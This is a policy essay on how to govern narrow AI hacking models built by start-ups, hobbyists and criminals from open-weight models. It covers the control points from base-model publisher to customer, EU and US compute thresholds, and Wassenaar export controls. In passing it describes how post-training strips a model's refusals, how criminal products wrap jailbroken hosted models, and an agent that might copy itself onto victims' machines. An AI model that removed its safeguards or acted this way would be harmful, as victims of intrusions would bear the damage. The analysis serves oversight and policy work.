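# Governing specialised AI hacking models built outside the frontier labs

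## What these models are, who makes them and where they could be controlled

A narrow offensive-security model is an AI language model trained further mainly to find, prove or exploit weaknesses in software and networks. Its makers usually adapt a general model that another company has published for anyone to download. Since 2023, start-ups, academics, hobbyists and criminals have sold or given away such models, and by the summer of 2026 several security companies were selling them.

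Much of the debate about AI and hacking concerns the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies run their best models on their own computers, so they can monitor users and cut them off. They can't do this when a five-person team builds its own model from an open one that someone else released. Proposals for dealing with such products include extending AI safety law to small developers, licensing exports, restricting the underlying open models, making sellers vet their customers, making developers liable for damage, and leaving the tools alone while strengthening defence. All but the last need someone who is able to act, and for some of these products that person or organisation is hard to find.

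### Exploits, weights and harnesses

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses it to make a system do what its owner did not allow. *Show HN*, a June 2026 post by dk189 on the forum Hacker News, gives an example from Bank of Anthos, a demonstration banking program that Google publishes with some deliberate weaknesses. The program stores the amount of a transfer as a whole number with an upper limit. If the amount plus the fee exceeds that limit, the total wraps round to a negative number, the check against the customer's balance passes, and the customer can transfer money they don't have. The faulty arithmetic is the vulnerability, and a transfer request large enough to trigger it is the exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw.

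A penetration test is an attack on a system with its owner's permission. *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (Bessa, Claro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a vulnerability assessment, in which the tester only identifies flaws. A penetration tester also exploits them to learn how far a real intruder would get. The owner's permission makes the test lawful, but the tester types the same commands an intruder would, so the commands don't show whether the owner gave it.

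A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they are stored in a large file. The start-up Cosine has put online a coding model, *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27*, with about a trillion parameters. It takes up roughly 595 gigabytes, which fits on an external hard drive, but running it takes a server with several specialised chips. Smaller models need much less hardware. *Introducing Whiterabbitneo V3* (Vann, 2025) describes a security model with seven billion parameters that runs on a high-end MacBook. When a company publishes a model's weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone who has the file can copy, run and change it.

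Post-training means changing a finished model, called the base model. In fine-tuning, the maker shows the base model worked examples and adjusts its weights until its output resembles them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the maker's software rewards successful attempts. Hacking suits reinforcement learning unusually well because it is easy to check whether an exploit worked. Post-training can add skill, and it can separately remove a model's trained habit of refusing requests for help with attacks. A product's appeal may come from either effect.

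Fine-tuning an existing model for hacking can take very little computing power. Bessa and colleagues fine-tuned three open models for RedShell, which writes attack scripts for Windows machines, on a single consumer graphics card, and none took more than 47 minutes. By comparison, they note that other researchers needed 1,000 graphics chips for a day to train an earlier language model, RoBERTa, from scratch. A model fine-tuned on one consumer card is modest, though, and companies that further train the largest open models still need a cluster of chips.

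A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and runs it in a loop. The model proposes a command, the harness executes it, and the model uses the output to choose its next step. A harness can also divide a job among several copies of a model. Besides adding capability, the harness is a place to put controls, because it can block commands, restrict targets or require a human to approve an action.

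### Who makes them

The security start-up depthfirst introduced its first in-house model, dfs-mini1, on 31 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to depthfirst's *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning*, the company started with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained it by having it audit real code for known flaws inside thousands of isolated practice environments. The code came from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The company did not train the model to exploit the flaws it finds, but describes verifying flaws by exploiting them as a natural next step. A successor, dfs-large1, is among the models compared in depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), published in August.

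Cogent, another start-up, announced its model VR-1 on 27 July 2026. VR-1 takes over at the stage where depthfirst's first model stops. *How we built and benchmarked VR-1, our frontier cyber reasoning model* (Sng and Ravula) describes a test in which VR-1 began with the limited permissions of a software-deployment account and had to read one encrypted customer invoice. It succeeded by combining an exposed signing key, an internal runbook and an emergency-access role, none of which would have been enough alone. It is uncertain how much of this ability comes from the model's weights. SiliconANGLE's *Cogent Security debuts VR-1, a frontier model built to prove attack paths* (2026) reported that three general models came within a few percentage points of VR-1 when they ran in Cogent's harness.

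These companies give much the same reason for existing. Sng writes in *At Hugging Face, the Attacker's AI Had No Guardrails* that frontier models often refuse authorised security work because it resembles a real attack, and that Cogent uses post-trained open-weight models for that work instead. Sng proposes moving safety from the model's refusals to the surrounding system, through limited access, isolated execution, human approval and audit records. That may well be sound engineering, but a customer or thief who obtained the weights alone could run the model without those controls.

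Other makers publish their models' weights. The longest-running example is WhiteRabbitNeo, which first appeared in December 2023 and whose main sponsor is the software company Kindo. Vann's version 3 followed in May 2025, built on Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 Coder and trained on more than a million security and operations questions and answers. Kindo advertises the series as "uncensored". In SecurityWeek's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, Kindo's head of product, Andy Manoske, said that adversaries could use the model equally well, and compared it with Metasploit, a public collection of exploits that defenders came to rely on after early hostility. The series has since changed its name, and Kindo's *Deep Hat v2* presents the latest version, with 30 billion parameters, as a proprietary product. The older weights remain available.

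Academics publish on such models too. RedShell is one example, and *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which spots flaws in code and was trained to reason about what a program does at each point rather than match patterns. A single person can also build one. In August 2026, *k3-sec-8b* (bebrws) reported on a small attack-and-defence model made from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with a final training run of about 42 minutes on one data-centre chip. The first three versions did worse than the unmodified base model on the developer's own ten-task test, so a model with "security" in its name has not necessarily gained much from its training.

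Criminal products have had the most publicity, but many are not specialised models. The original WormGPT, which went on sale in July 2023, apparently was one. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces it to the open model GPT-J, which the seller claimed to have fine-tuned on malware-related data. The seller soon closed the project, complaining of the attention. A successor, WormGPT 4, went on sale in September 2025 at $50 a month or $220 for life. Its developers will not say whether they trained a model or only found prompts that get round another model's refusals. Researchers at Cato Networks told The Record, in *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, that one of two other products sold under the WormGPT name was a thin layer over Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company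 Mistral.

The difference matters for control because xAI can close the account that a Grok wrapper uses, but Mistral cannot shut off a copy of Mixtral on a private server. Such wrappers seem to be common. The security firm Rapid7 found that most underground offerings depend on jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals), repackaged commercial services or fine-tuned open models. ReliaQuest reviewed criminal forums and reports that most criminals see little point in building their own models.

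### Why the labs' safeguards stop at the weights

Frontier labs train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also monitor use, in OpenAI's case with production classifiers, separate programs that normally block high-risk hacking activity, according to the research firm Forrester. They ban accounts and keep their strongest security models for approved organisations. A lab can also withdraw a model. *qwable v1*, by the hobbyist lordx64, reports that Anthropic suspended its model Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026 under US export-control directives. These controls work because users' requests have to pass through the lab's computers. Once the weights are on someone else's machine, the lab cannot monitor use, ban the user or withdraw the model. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but its new holder can train the refusals away. OpenAI is in this position with gpt-oss-120b,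 like any other publisher of open weights. Even after a lab withdraws a model, people may still have records of its output to train other models on. lordx64 trained on material derived from 953 recorded Fable 5 sessions, all collected before the suspension.

### The chain of control points

If the labs cannot act, someone else might be able to at a control point, which is a step between making a model and using it where some party can be required to check it, refuse it or answer for it. Nine control points come up repeatedly.

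| Control point | What the party provides | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the base model | The open weights | Test for hacking skill before release, hold the weights back, set licence terms |
| Supplier of training material | Worked examples, practice targets, other models' output | Limit who obtains it and for what use |
| Provider of computing power | Chips for the training run | Ask who is renting and why |
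| Post-trainer | The specialised weights | Test the result, keep records, decide on release |
| Repository | Storage and downloads | Take a model down or require approval |
| Hosting service | A running copy of the model | Log requests, filter them, suspend users |
| Harness builder | Tools and the working loop | Restrict targets and actions |
| Seller | The contract | Identify the buyer and refuse the sale |
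| Customer | The choice of target | Get permission, answer for damage |

ArgusRed, the Cosine tool that dk189 announced on Hacker News, passes nearly all of them. In one mode, it reads a customer's code and reports flaws. In the other, it attacks a live system in an isolated environment and shows proof that the exploit worked.

Cosine's model is built on Kimi K2.6, whose weights were released by Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab. After the release, Moonshot had little control over how the model was used. Its licence requires users above a certain size to credit the model, and dk189 says Cosine is below the threshold. The training material was a decade of write-ups from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden token. Contestants publish these write-ups so that others can learn from them, so it is hard to see who could have refused to supply them.

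Computing power looks more promising. dk189 recalls fighting for stable access to chips and watching a cluster stand half idle with nodes that nobody could book. That sounds like rented capacity, in which case a provider existed that could have asked what the job was. (The makers of RedShell, with their one graphics card, had nobody to ask them.)

Cosine did the post-training, work that a team of five could do, according to dk189. In a Reddit post that appears in OffSeq's *Trained a model for cybersecurity*, the developer of a cybersecurity model admits to having a background in language models but not in security, and asks readers how to test the model responsibly. The developer was therefore seeking advice from strangers at the step where careful evaluation would help most. Cosine kept its attack model's weights to itself, so the finished model did not go through a repository.

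From here on, Cosine fills every role except the customer's. It built the harness, hosts the model and sells the product. A program on the customer's machine reads the code and sends parts of it to Cosine's servers, so the company can see what people are scanning. Anyone can try the scanning mode, but the attack mode is available only after a booked call. Cosine is targeting small and medium-sized companies that cannot get into the labs' own access programmes.

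When one company holds all four positions, a regulator needs to contact only that company, but no outsider checks its work in any of them. dk189 openly raised the hardest problem, asking the forum how to restrict access to a tool like this when proving control of a web domain doesn't prove permission to attack it. Another reader observed that Cosine had the same policy as Anthropic and OpenAI, only with its own criteria. dk189 did not really dispute this, replying that the policy makes sense but leaves much of the market unserved.

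### Three test cases

Three invented cases, each close to something that already exists, serve as a common test for the proposals.

The first is the hosted service, in which a small company post-trains an open-weight model to find and exploit flaws, keeps the new weights on its own servers and sells access. ArgusRed roughly fit this description in June 2026. Like a frontier lab, the company can see requests and suspend users, but so far nothing requires it to do either.

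Some developers publish their models' weights. The hobbyist bebrws, for example, modified an open model at home and uploaded the result to a public repository, free and under a permissive licence. The repository can remove the page, but it cannot recall copies that others have made. The hosting company Featherless lists Kindo's first Deep Hat model under its original name (Featherless' *DeepHat-V1-7B*, 2025) and also carries uploads of it from two unrelated accounts. One upload is renamed KALI-V1, and the other was added in July 2026. The original's licence forbids military use, but this can be enforced only if someone discovers a breach. The terms of the first WhiteRabbitNeo release made the user solely responsible for any consequences. Misuse also does not require a willing host. Researchers at SentinelOne and Censys, who studied thousands of open-model installations over 293 days, warned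 in Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that criminals could easily commandeer the computers running them.

The last test case is private delivery. A contractor post-trains a model, builds a harness for it and hands both to a foreign government, which runs them on its own machines with no connection back to the contractor. Because there is no public listing and the contractor cannot see any logs, the sale is the only point at which anyone outside that government has any control. The technical work involved is already an ordinary commercial service. In *Announcing our Partnership with Mimic* (2026), Cosine offers security models that run entirely on the customer's premises, for defence and regulated industries in Britain and the EU. In *Sovereign AI you control*, it offers to post-train whichever open-weight model the customer prefers. Both offers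 are public and have a stated defensive purpose, while the test case involves the same mode of delivery without those assurances.

| | Hosted service | Published weights | Private delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the modified weights | The company | Anyone who downloads them | The contractor and the government |
| Who can see how the model is used | The company | Each user, or that user's host | The government |
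| Who knows the customer | The company | Usually nobody | The contractor |
| What someone can still stop after release | All access | New downloads from that repository | Updates and support |

Makers move quickly between these arrangements. Cosine was selling hosted access in June 2026 and advertising on-premises security models by mid-August. Kindo moved away from open release, keeping its newest weights private while its earlier ones continued to circulate. A rule that fits only one arrangement would give makers who dislike it a reason to switch to another, and switching seems to take a couple of months.

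## The case for extending AI safety law to small specialised models

Whether AI safety law in Europe and the United States covers a model depends mostly on how much computing power was used to train it. Computing power is a convenient proxy for danger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and more of it has usually produced a more capable general model. But it poorly reflects the danger of a hacking model made by post-training, because the maker does only the last small part of the training and inherits the rest from the base model.

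The law could instead cover small specialised models based on what they can do. If a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in real systems exceeded an agreed level, its maker would have to test it, keep records, report serious incidents and answer to a regulator, however little it cost to train.

### Where the present rules stop

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document it and comply with copyright law. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is legally presumed to pose "systemic risk", roughly the potential for serious harm across the EU market.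 Its provider must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights.

Most makers of hacking models start from someone else's model, so the rule for modifiers matters more to them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. A modifier who cannot estimate that computing power uses a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its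 *General FAQ*, and those who do have duties only for their own changes.

The one-third test also applies only to developers who modify someone else's model. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that anything the original developer later does to its own model counts as part of that model's lifecycle. If Moonshot AI trained a hacking version of Kimi, whatever duties it already had for Kimi would cover that version too, but when Cosine does the same training, nobody has a duty to assess the change.

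EU law does allow regulators to consider a model's capabilities as well as its computing power. The one-third figure is only a presumption, and the Commission judges modifications case by case. It can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of "the most advanced models", a standard that Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes as deliberately broad. But these rules cover only general-purpose models. PYMNTS reports that a model trained for one task, such as transcribing speech, is exempt however much computing power it uses. A hacking model built on a general-purpose one can usually still do other tasks, such as writing an essay, so it probably counts as general-purpose too, though its maker would have an incentive to argue otherwise.

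American states set the line higher. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble California's law, uses the same figure. (Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.) A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as "large" and must publish and follow a safety framework. The revenue test only determines which developers have these extra duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. In California, a smaller company above 10²⁶ operations must still publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical incidents.

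California's computing-power total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York's amended wording appears to follow this. It is unclear whether a modifier must also count the computing power that someone else used to train the base model. If so, a start-up that briefly fine-tuned a base model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would become a frontier developer. On a narrower reading, the clause only stops a lab from splitting its own training into stages to stay below the threshold.

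The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model trained on a frontier model's output, provided the computing cost more than $5 million. That would have been a rare attempt to regulate capabilities passed from one model to another, but lordx64's model, made from recorded Fable 5 sessions, almost certainly cost far too little to be covered.

### A worked example

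Suppose a start-up post-trains a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on one billion tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for any given token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The start-up's run therefore takes

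6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for that training, a third of which is about 10²⁴.

| Legal line | Operations | Multiple of the start-up's run |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | about 520 |
| EU, modifier presumed to be a provider (a third of Kimi K2) | about 10²⁴ | about 5,200 |
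| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 52,000 |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | about 520,000 |

Both runs use the same number of active parameters, so the one-third rule here depends only on the number of training tokens. The start-up would need more than five trillion tokens to cross the threshold, and Cosine's contest write-ups surely contain a tiny fraction of that.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them. Generation adds two operations per parameter per token. If the model generates 100 billion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them, the total is about 2.6 × 10²² operations, which is still only about a fortieth of the one-third rule's threshold.

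Counting the base model's computing power as well does little to bring specialised models over the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2's training and the start-up's run together come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and even a successor with three times Kimi K2's training would stay just under the threshold. The lab's general model can therefore be below the threshold before anyone specialises it.

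Small projects fall even further below the EU's compute thresholds. An annex to the European Commission (2025) guidelines also allows compute to be estimated from hardware, essentially by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, bebrws's 42-minute run on one chip comes to about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one forty-thousandth of the EU's lowest threshold.

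Simply lowering the computing power thresholds would be a bad fix. A threshold low enough to cover bebrws would also cover almost everyone who has ever fine-tuned a language model, including for customer service or tax returns. The best argument for a capability test is that regulators can't use computing power to tell a small hacking model from any other small model.

### What the federal proposals would cover

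By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, uses California's 10²⁶ threshold and nearly the same language on fine-tuning. To be covered, a model must also be "designed for generality of output", so the developer of a sufficiently specialised model could argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. The main duties apply only to large developers. A developer must publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor only if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million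 and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Independent assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A team of five, like Cosine's, falls far below both sets of thresholds.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk fits hacking models well. It covers a model that helps with a cyber weapon in ways not publicly available, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The drafters evidently had this kind of danger in mind, but they addressed it only in very large models.

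The bill would let an official raise the thresholds but not lower them. When adjusting them, the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend its 10²⁵ threshold in either direction.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff's office says the bill targets "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment and make developers liable for some of their models' actions. Its sponsors call the companies it would regulate "frontier labs" in *Jacobs,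 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). If "frontier" and "advanced" keep their usual meanings, neither proposal would cover a company that post-trains someone else's model, though a definition based on "most dangerous" could include it.

An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, came close to doing this. It covered general-purpose models and models designed to produce output relating to biology, chemistry, nuclear development or "cyber capabilities", but in both cases it required more than 10²⁶ operations. Dropping that requirement for the specialised models would have created a version of the capability rule, though a crude one, because output relating to "cyber capabilities" includes that of a program that only detects intrusions.

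### Cost, measurement and makers abroad

Officials have mostly left small developers out on purpose. A Commission spokesperson said that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, one supporter praised the bill's spending test for sparing smaller innovators federal red tape. The investor David Sacks similarly warned that a draft bill from Anthropic with a 10²⁵ threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

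Sacks was objecting to a threshold based on computing power, though. A threshold based on hacking capability would spare most of Silicon Valley, because a model for drafting contracts is unlikely to pass a test of breaking into servers. The cost would fall mainly on companies that sell hacking capability. Some of them, including depthfirst and Cogent, already pay to benchmark their own models, so a law would mainly add an outside check.

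Hobbyists are a harder case. A short screening test might be enough for most of them, with a full evaluation only for models that score well. A ten-task test like bebrws's would be far too small to show that a high-scoring model is safe, but it could identify some models that don't need a regulator's attention.

Measurement is the more serious difficulty. There is no settled threshold for dangerous hacking skill, and it isn't obvious what a regulator should test. Testing the weights alone would leave out what the harness adds, while testing the whole product could make the model seem more capable than it is. General models nearly matched Cogent's VR-1 in the same harness, so a fixed threshold low enough to cover VR-1 might also cover them.

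One answer is to compare the modified model with its base in the same harness and base regulation on the difference. This would be close to the EU's idea of a "significant change", without the computing test. The comparison would have to measure what each model does when asked, including its refusals. Otherwise a maker could remove a base model's refusals, add no skill and pass. The comparison could still miss a maker who starts from a capable base that rarely refuses, changes very little and sells a dangerous product.

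Extending the law would also require more people to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and that a private industry of assessors would have to be built from nothing. That warning concerns roughly five frontier labs, and small makers would add many more models. Small makers would also compete with frontier developers for assessors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A capability rule could start with companies that sell exploitation tools and leave free hobby projects for later, but this would give some makers a reason to publish their weights instead of selling their tools.

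Any national law has limited power over makers abroad. The AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a foreign company selling hosted access to European customers would have something to lose by ignoring it. But the criminals selling WormGPT 4 would have no such reason to comply, and neither would a hobbyist who uploads weights under a pseudonym.

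Regulators can at least identify the contractor in the private-delivery case, and a capability rule could require tests before the model is delivered. But national security exemptions might still exclude the sale. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European contractor supplying an intelligence agency could remain outside the law even if the EU replaced every computing threshold with a test of hacking skill.

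## The case for licensing exports under the intrusion-software rules

AI safety law may not cover a contractor that sells a hacking model to a foreign intelligence agency, but the sale is still an export, and governments already require licences to export some hacking tools. Licensing lets officials consider who is buying a tool and why, regardless of how much computing power went into making it. However, diplomats agreed the current rules in 2013 with spyware in mind, and applying them to a model that writes exploits takes some work.

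### The Wassenaar Arrangement and national law

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to coordinate their controls on exports of conventional arms and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It dates from 1996 and aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of weapons, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The United States, Britain, India, Russia and nearly all EU countries belong to it, but China and Israel do not.

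Wassenaar's members agree on lists of items, but Wassenaar issues no licences and cannot punish an exporter. Each state puts the lists into its own law and decides which sales to allow. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. The EU's common list is Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. The latest version, the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), applies directly in every member state, but national authorities handle the licences.

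### What the entries cover

To count as intrusion software, a program must meet two conditions, according to an early post on the legal website Just Security. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that confines a program. It must also extract or change data on a device, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. The US version of the definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and digital rights management, according to the law firm WSGR.

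Most spyware and many exploits fit this definition. The lists control related tools and knowledge, but not intrusion software itself.

| Wassenaar entry | US number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | 4A005 | Systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified to do the same |
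| 4.E.1.a | 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using those tools |
| 4.E.1.c | 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |

A spyware company therefore needs permission to export the console an operator uses to infect phones and send them commands, but not the implant installed on the phone. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* confirm that even an unpublished zero-day exploit is outside 4D004. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security they wanted to curb trade in systems like FinFisher, spyware marketed to secret police, without restricting the exploits security researchers exchange.

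After a long dispute over the rules' effect on research, Wassenaar narrowed the wording in 2017, and BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) brought the narrower wording into US law. The technology entries now exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means finding, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

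### Who needs a licence

US law requires a licence to export these items to almost any country, but a broad exemption called License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) removes the requirement for most sales. Whether the exemption applies depends on the customer and the country's group, according to the current text of *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations). Group D:1 contains countries that raise national-security concerns, such as China, and D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. Groups D:2 to D:4 concern nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology, and in 2021 they included Israel. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba.

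| Destination | Government customer | Private customer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups D and E | No licence | No licence |
| Only in D:2, D:3 or D:4 | Licence, with narrow exceptions | No licence |
| In D:1 or D:5 | Licence, with narrow exceptions | Licence, except for financial firms, insurers, civil health providers, US subsidiaries, vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
| In E:1 or E:2 | Licence | Licence |

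The rules define "government" broadly, to include anyone acting on a government's behalf and, for example, a telecoms company in which a government controls a quarter of the votes. The exceptions are narrow, and mostly let American companies help the police and national incident-response teams in a few friendly countries deal with attacks.

Regardless of destination, a seller also cannot use the exemption if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool against a computer system without the owner's permission. Many penetration-testing products contain encryption and come under older encryption entries instead, which have a separate exemption. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes how BIS closed this potential loophole in May 2022 by adding the same condition to that exemption.

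The EU controls the same tools through Annex I of its regulation, and Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. It covers items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs a licence if a national authority warns it that such an item may be meant for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that finds such a use through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

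A model trained to break into phones and copy messages might well fall under Article 5. A model trained to attack company servers probably would not, because its maker did not design it for watching people, even if a police force could use it that way.

### Does a model "generate" intrusion software?

4D004 covers an exploit-writing model only if the model is software, its maker specially designed or modified it for generation, command and control, or delivery, and what it generates or delivers is intrusion software. Each of these conditions is open to argument.

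According to BIS, the US regulations define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. A harness is plainly software. Weights are harder to classify because they are numbers that another program reads. They might instead be "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in 2026 that AI models may count as either.

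Whether weights count as technology or software matters because giving a foreign employee in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export, while giving them a program in executable form does not. If weights are technology, a start-up could be exporting its model when it gives its own foreign engineers access to the weights, although ACE would usually permit this.

The second element is special design. In eCFR's *Specially designed*, part of the separate US arms regulations, the test is whether development gave the item properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* uses the same phrase for dual-use items. BIS gives the example of an imaginary product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. If technologies A, B and C can get it only to 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings it to 400, only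 D and E are peculiarly responsible.

By analogy, the base model supplies A, B and C, and post-training supplies D and E. The analogy works well if the base model cannot write a working exploit and the post-trained model can, but it works badly for a product like Cogent's VR-1, which general models nearly matched in the same harness. Cogent could argue that VR-1's advantage comes from its harness rather than its weights. Similarly, a developer who had only removed a base model's refusals could argue that the base model already had the skill. An official might answer that nobody could readily use that skill until the developer changed the weights.

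Intent may be easier to establish than skill. SIPRI suggests looking for intent in the training data, because how the maker selects and labels examples reflects what it wants the model to do. Cosine's contest write-ups would be good evidence of intent, unlike a general scrape of the web.

"Generation" seems the easiest element to satisfy, because writing an exploit is generating it in the ordinary sense of the word. The negotiators were thinking of products that assemble and deploy spyware, but BIS gives the functions listed in its entries their dictionary meaning unless a regulation defines them. A harness that launches exploits and then directs the compromised machine would also satisfy "delivery" and "command and control".

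A model that only finds flaws would satisfy none of them. BIS says that the entries do not cover a vulnerability scanner that never exploits what it finds, or a penetration-testing tool that is not designed to avoid monitoring tools. Entry 4D004 therefore probably does not cover dfs-mini1, which depthfirst trained to find flaws but not to exploit them, or ArgusRed's code-reading mode. It is more likely to cover ArgusRed's attack mode.

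The last element, that the product must be intrusion software, excludes some effective attacks. The oversized transfer request that defeats Bank of Anthos changes account data, but it gets past a faulty balance check rather than a sandbox or an antivirus program, and it is arguably not software. VR-1 reached its encrypted invoice with an exposed key and an emergency-access role. An intruder who did the same would have used real credentials and might never have run intrusion software. A model could be very good at such attacks and still generate little that meets the definition.

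An AI agent that copies itself onto a victim's computer and writes new exploits there could fall outside the controls, because it is itself intrusion software as well as a tool for generating it. BIS says that a program that is intrusion software remains so even if it is also designed to generate or command other intrusion software. The argument is much weaker for a model that stays on the attacker's server and sends instructions from there.

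If the weights are technology, 4E001.c may fit better than 4D004, because it covers information for developing intrusion software and has no "generation" requirement. A draft published in the Federal Register (2015), which BIS later withdrew, included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them in such technology. Weights trained on a company's private exploit research might count as that research in another form. The 400 MHz problem would remain, however, because the entry covers only information peculiarly responsible for the result.

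### The three test cases

#### Hosted service

Hosted access is probably not an export under US law, because an export normally requires the item to leave the country and a hosted model stays on its server. BIS says that an American tester who runs penetration-testing software from a US server for an overseas client needs no licence. A hosted service differs in that the foreign customer operates the software, but the software still doesn't leave the country.

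Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a software key that lets someone use a program needs the same authorisation as the program itself. Read literally, this might cover the login for a hosted hacking model. That reading is strained, because the provision mainly describes licence keys and their renewal, but a cautious company would want BIS to rule it out.

EU law defines exports to include making software available electronically to people outside the EU. That may give regulators more scope to require licences for hosted access, although the customer never receives the model. The US government can act against hosted models in other ways, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

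#### Published weights

The US export rules do not cover published weights. Under eCFR's *Published*, unclassified software and technology are not subject to the regulations once they have been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough. When bebrws put a hacking model in a public repository, this removed any licence requirement that might have applied to sending the same file privately. SIPRI notes that other countries also generally exempt material in the public domain.

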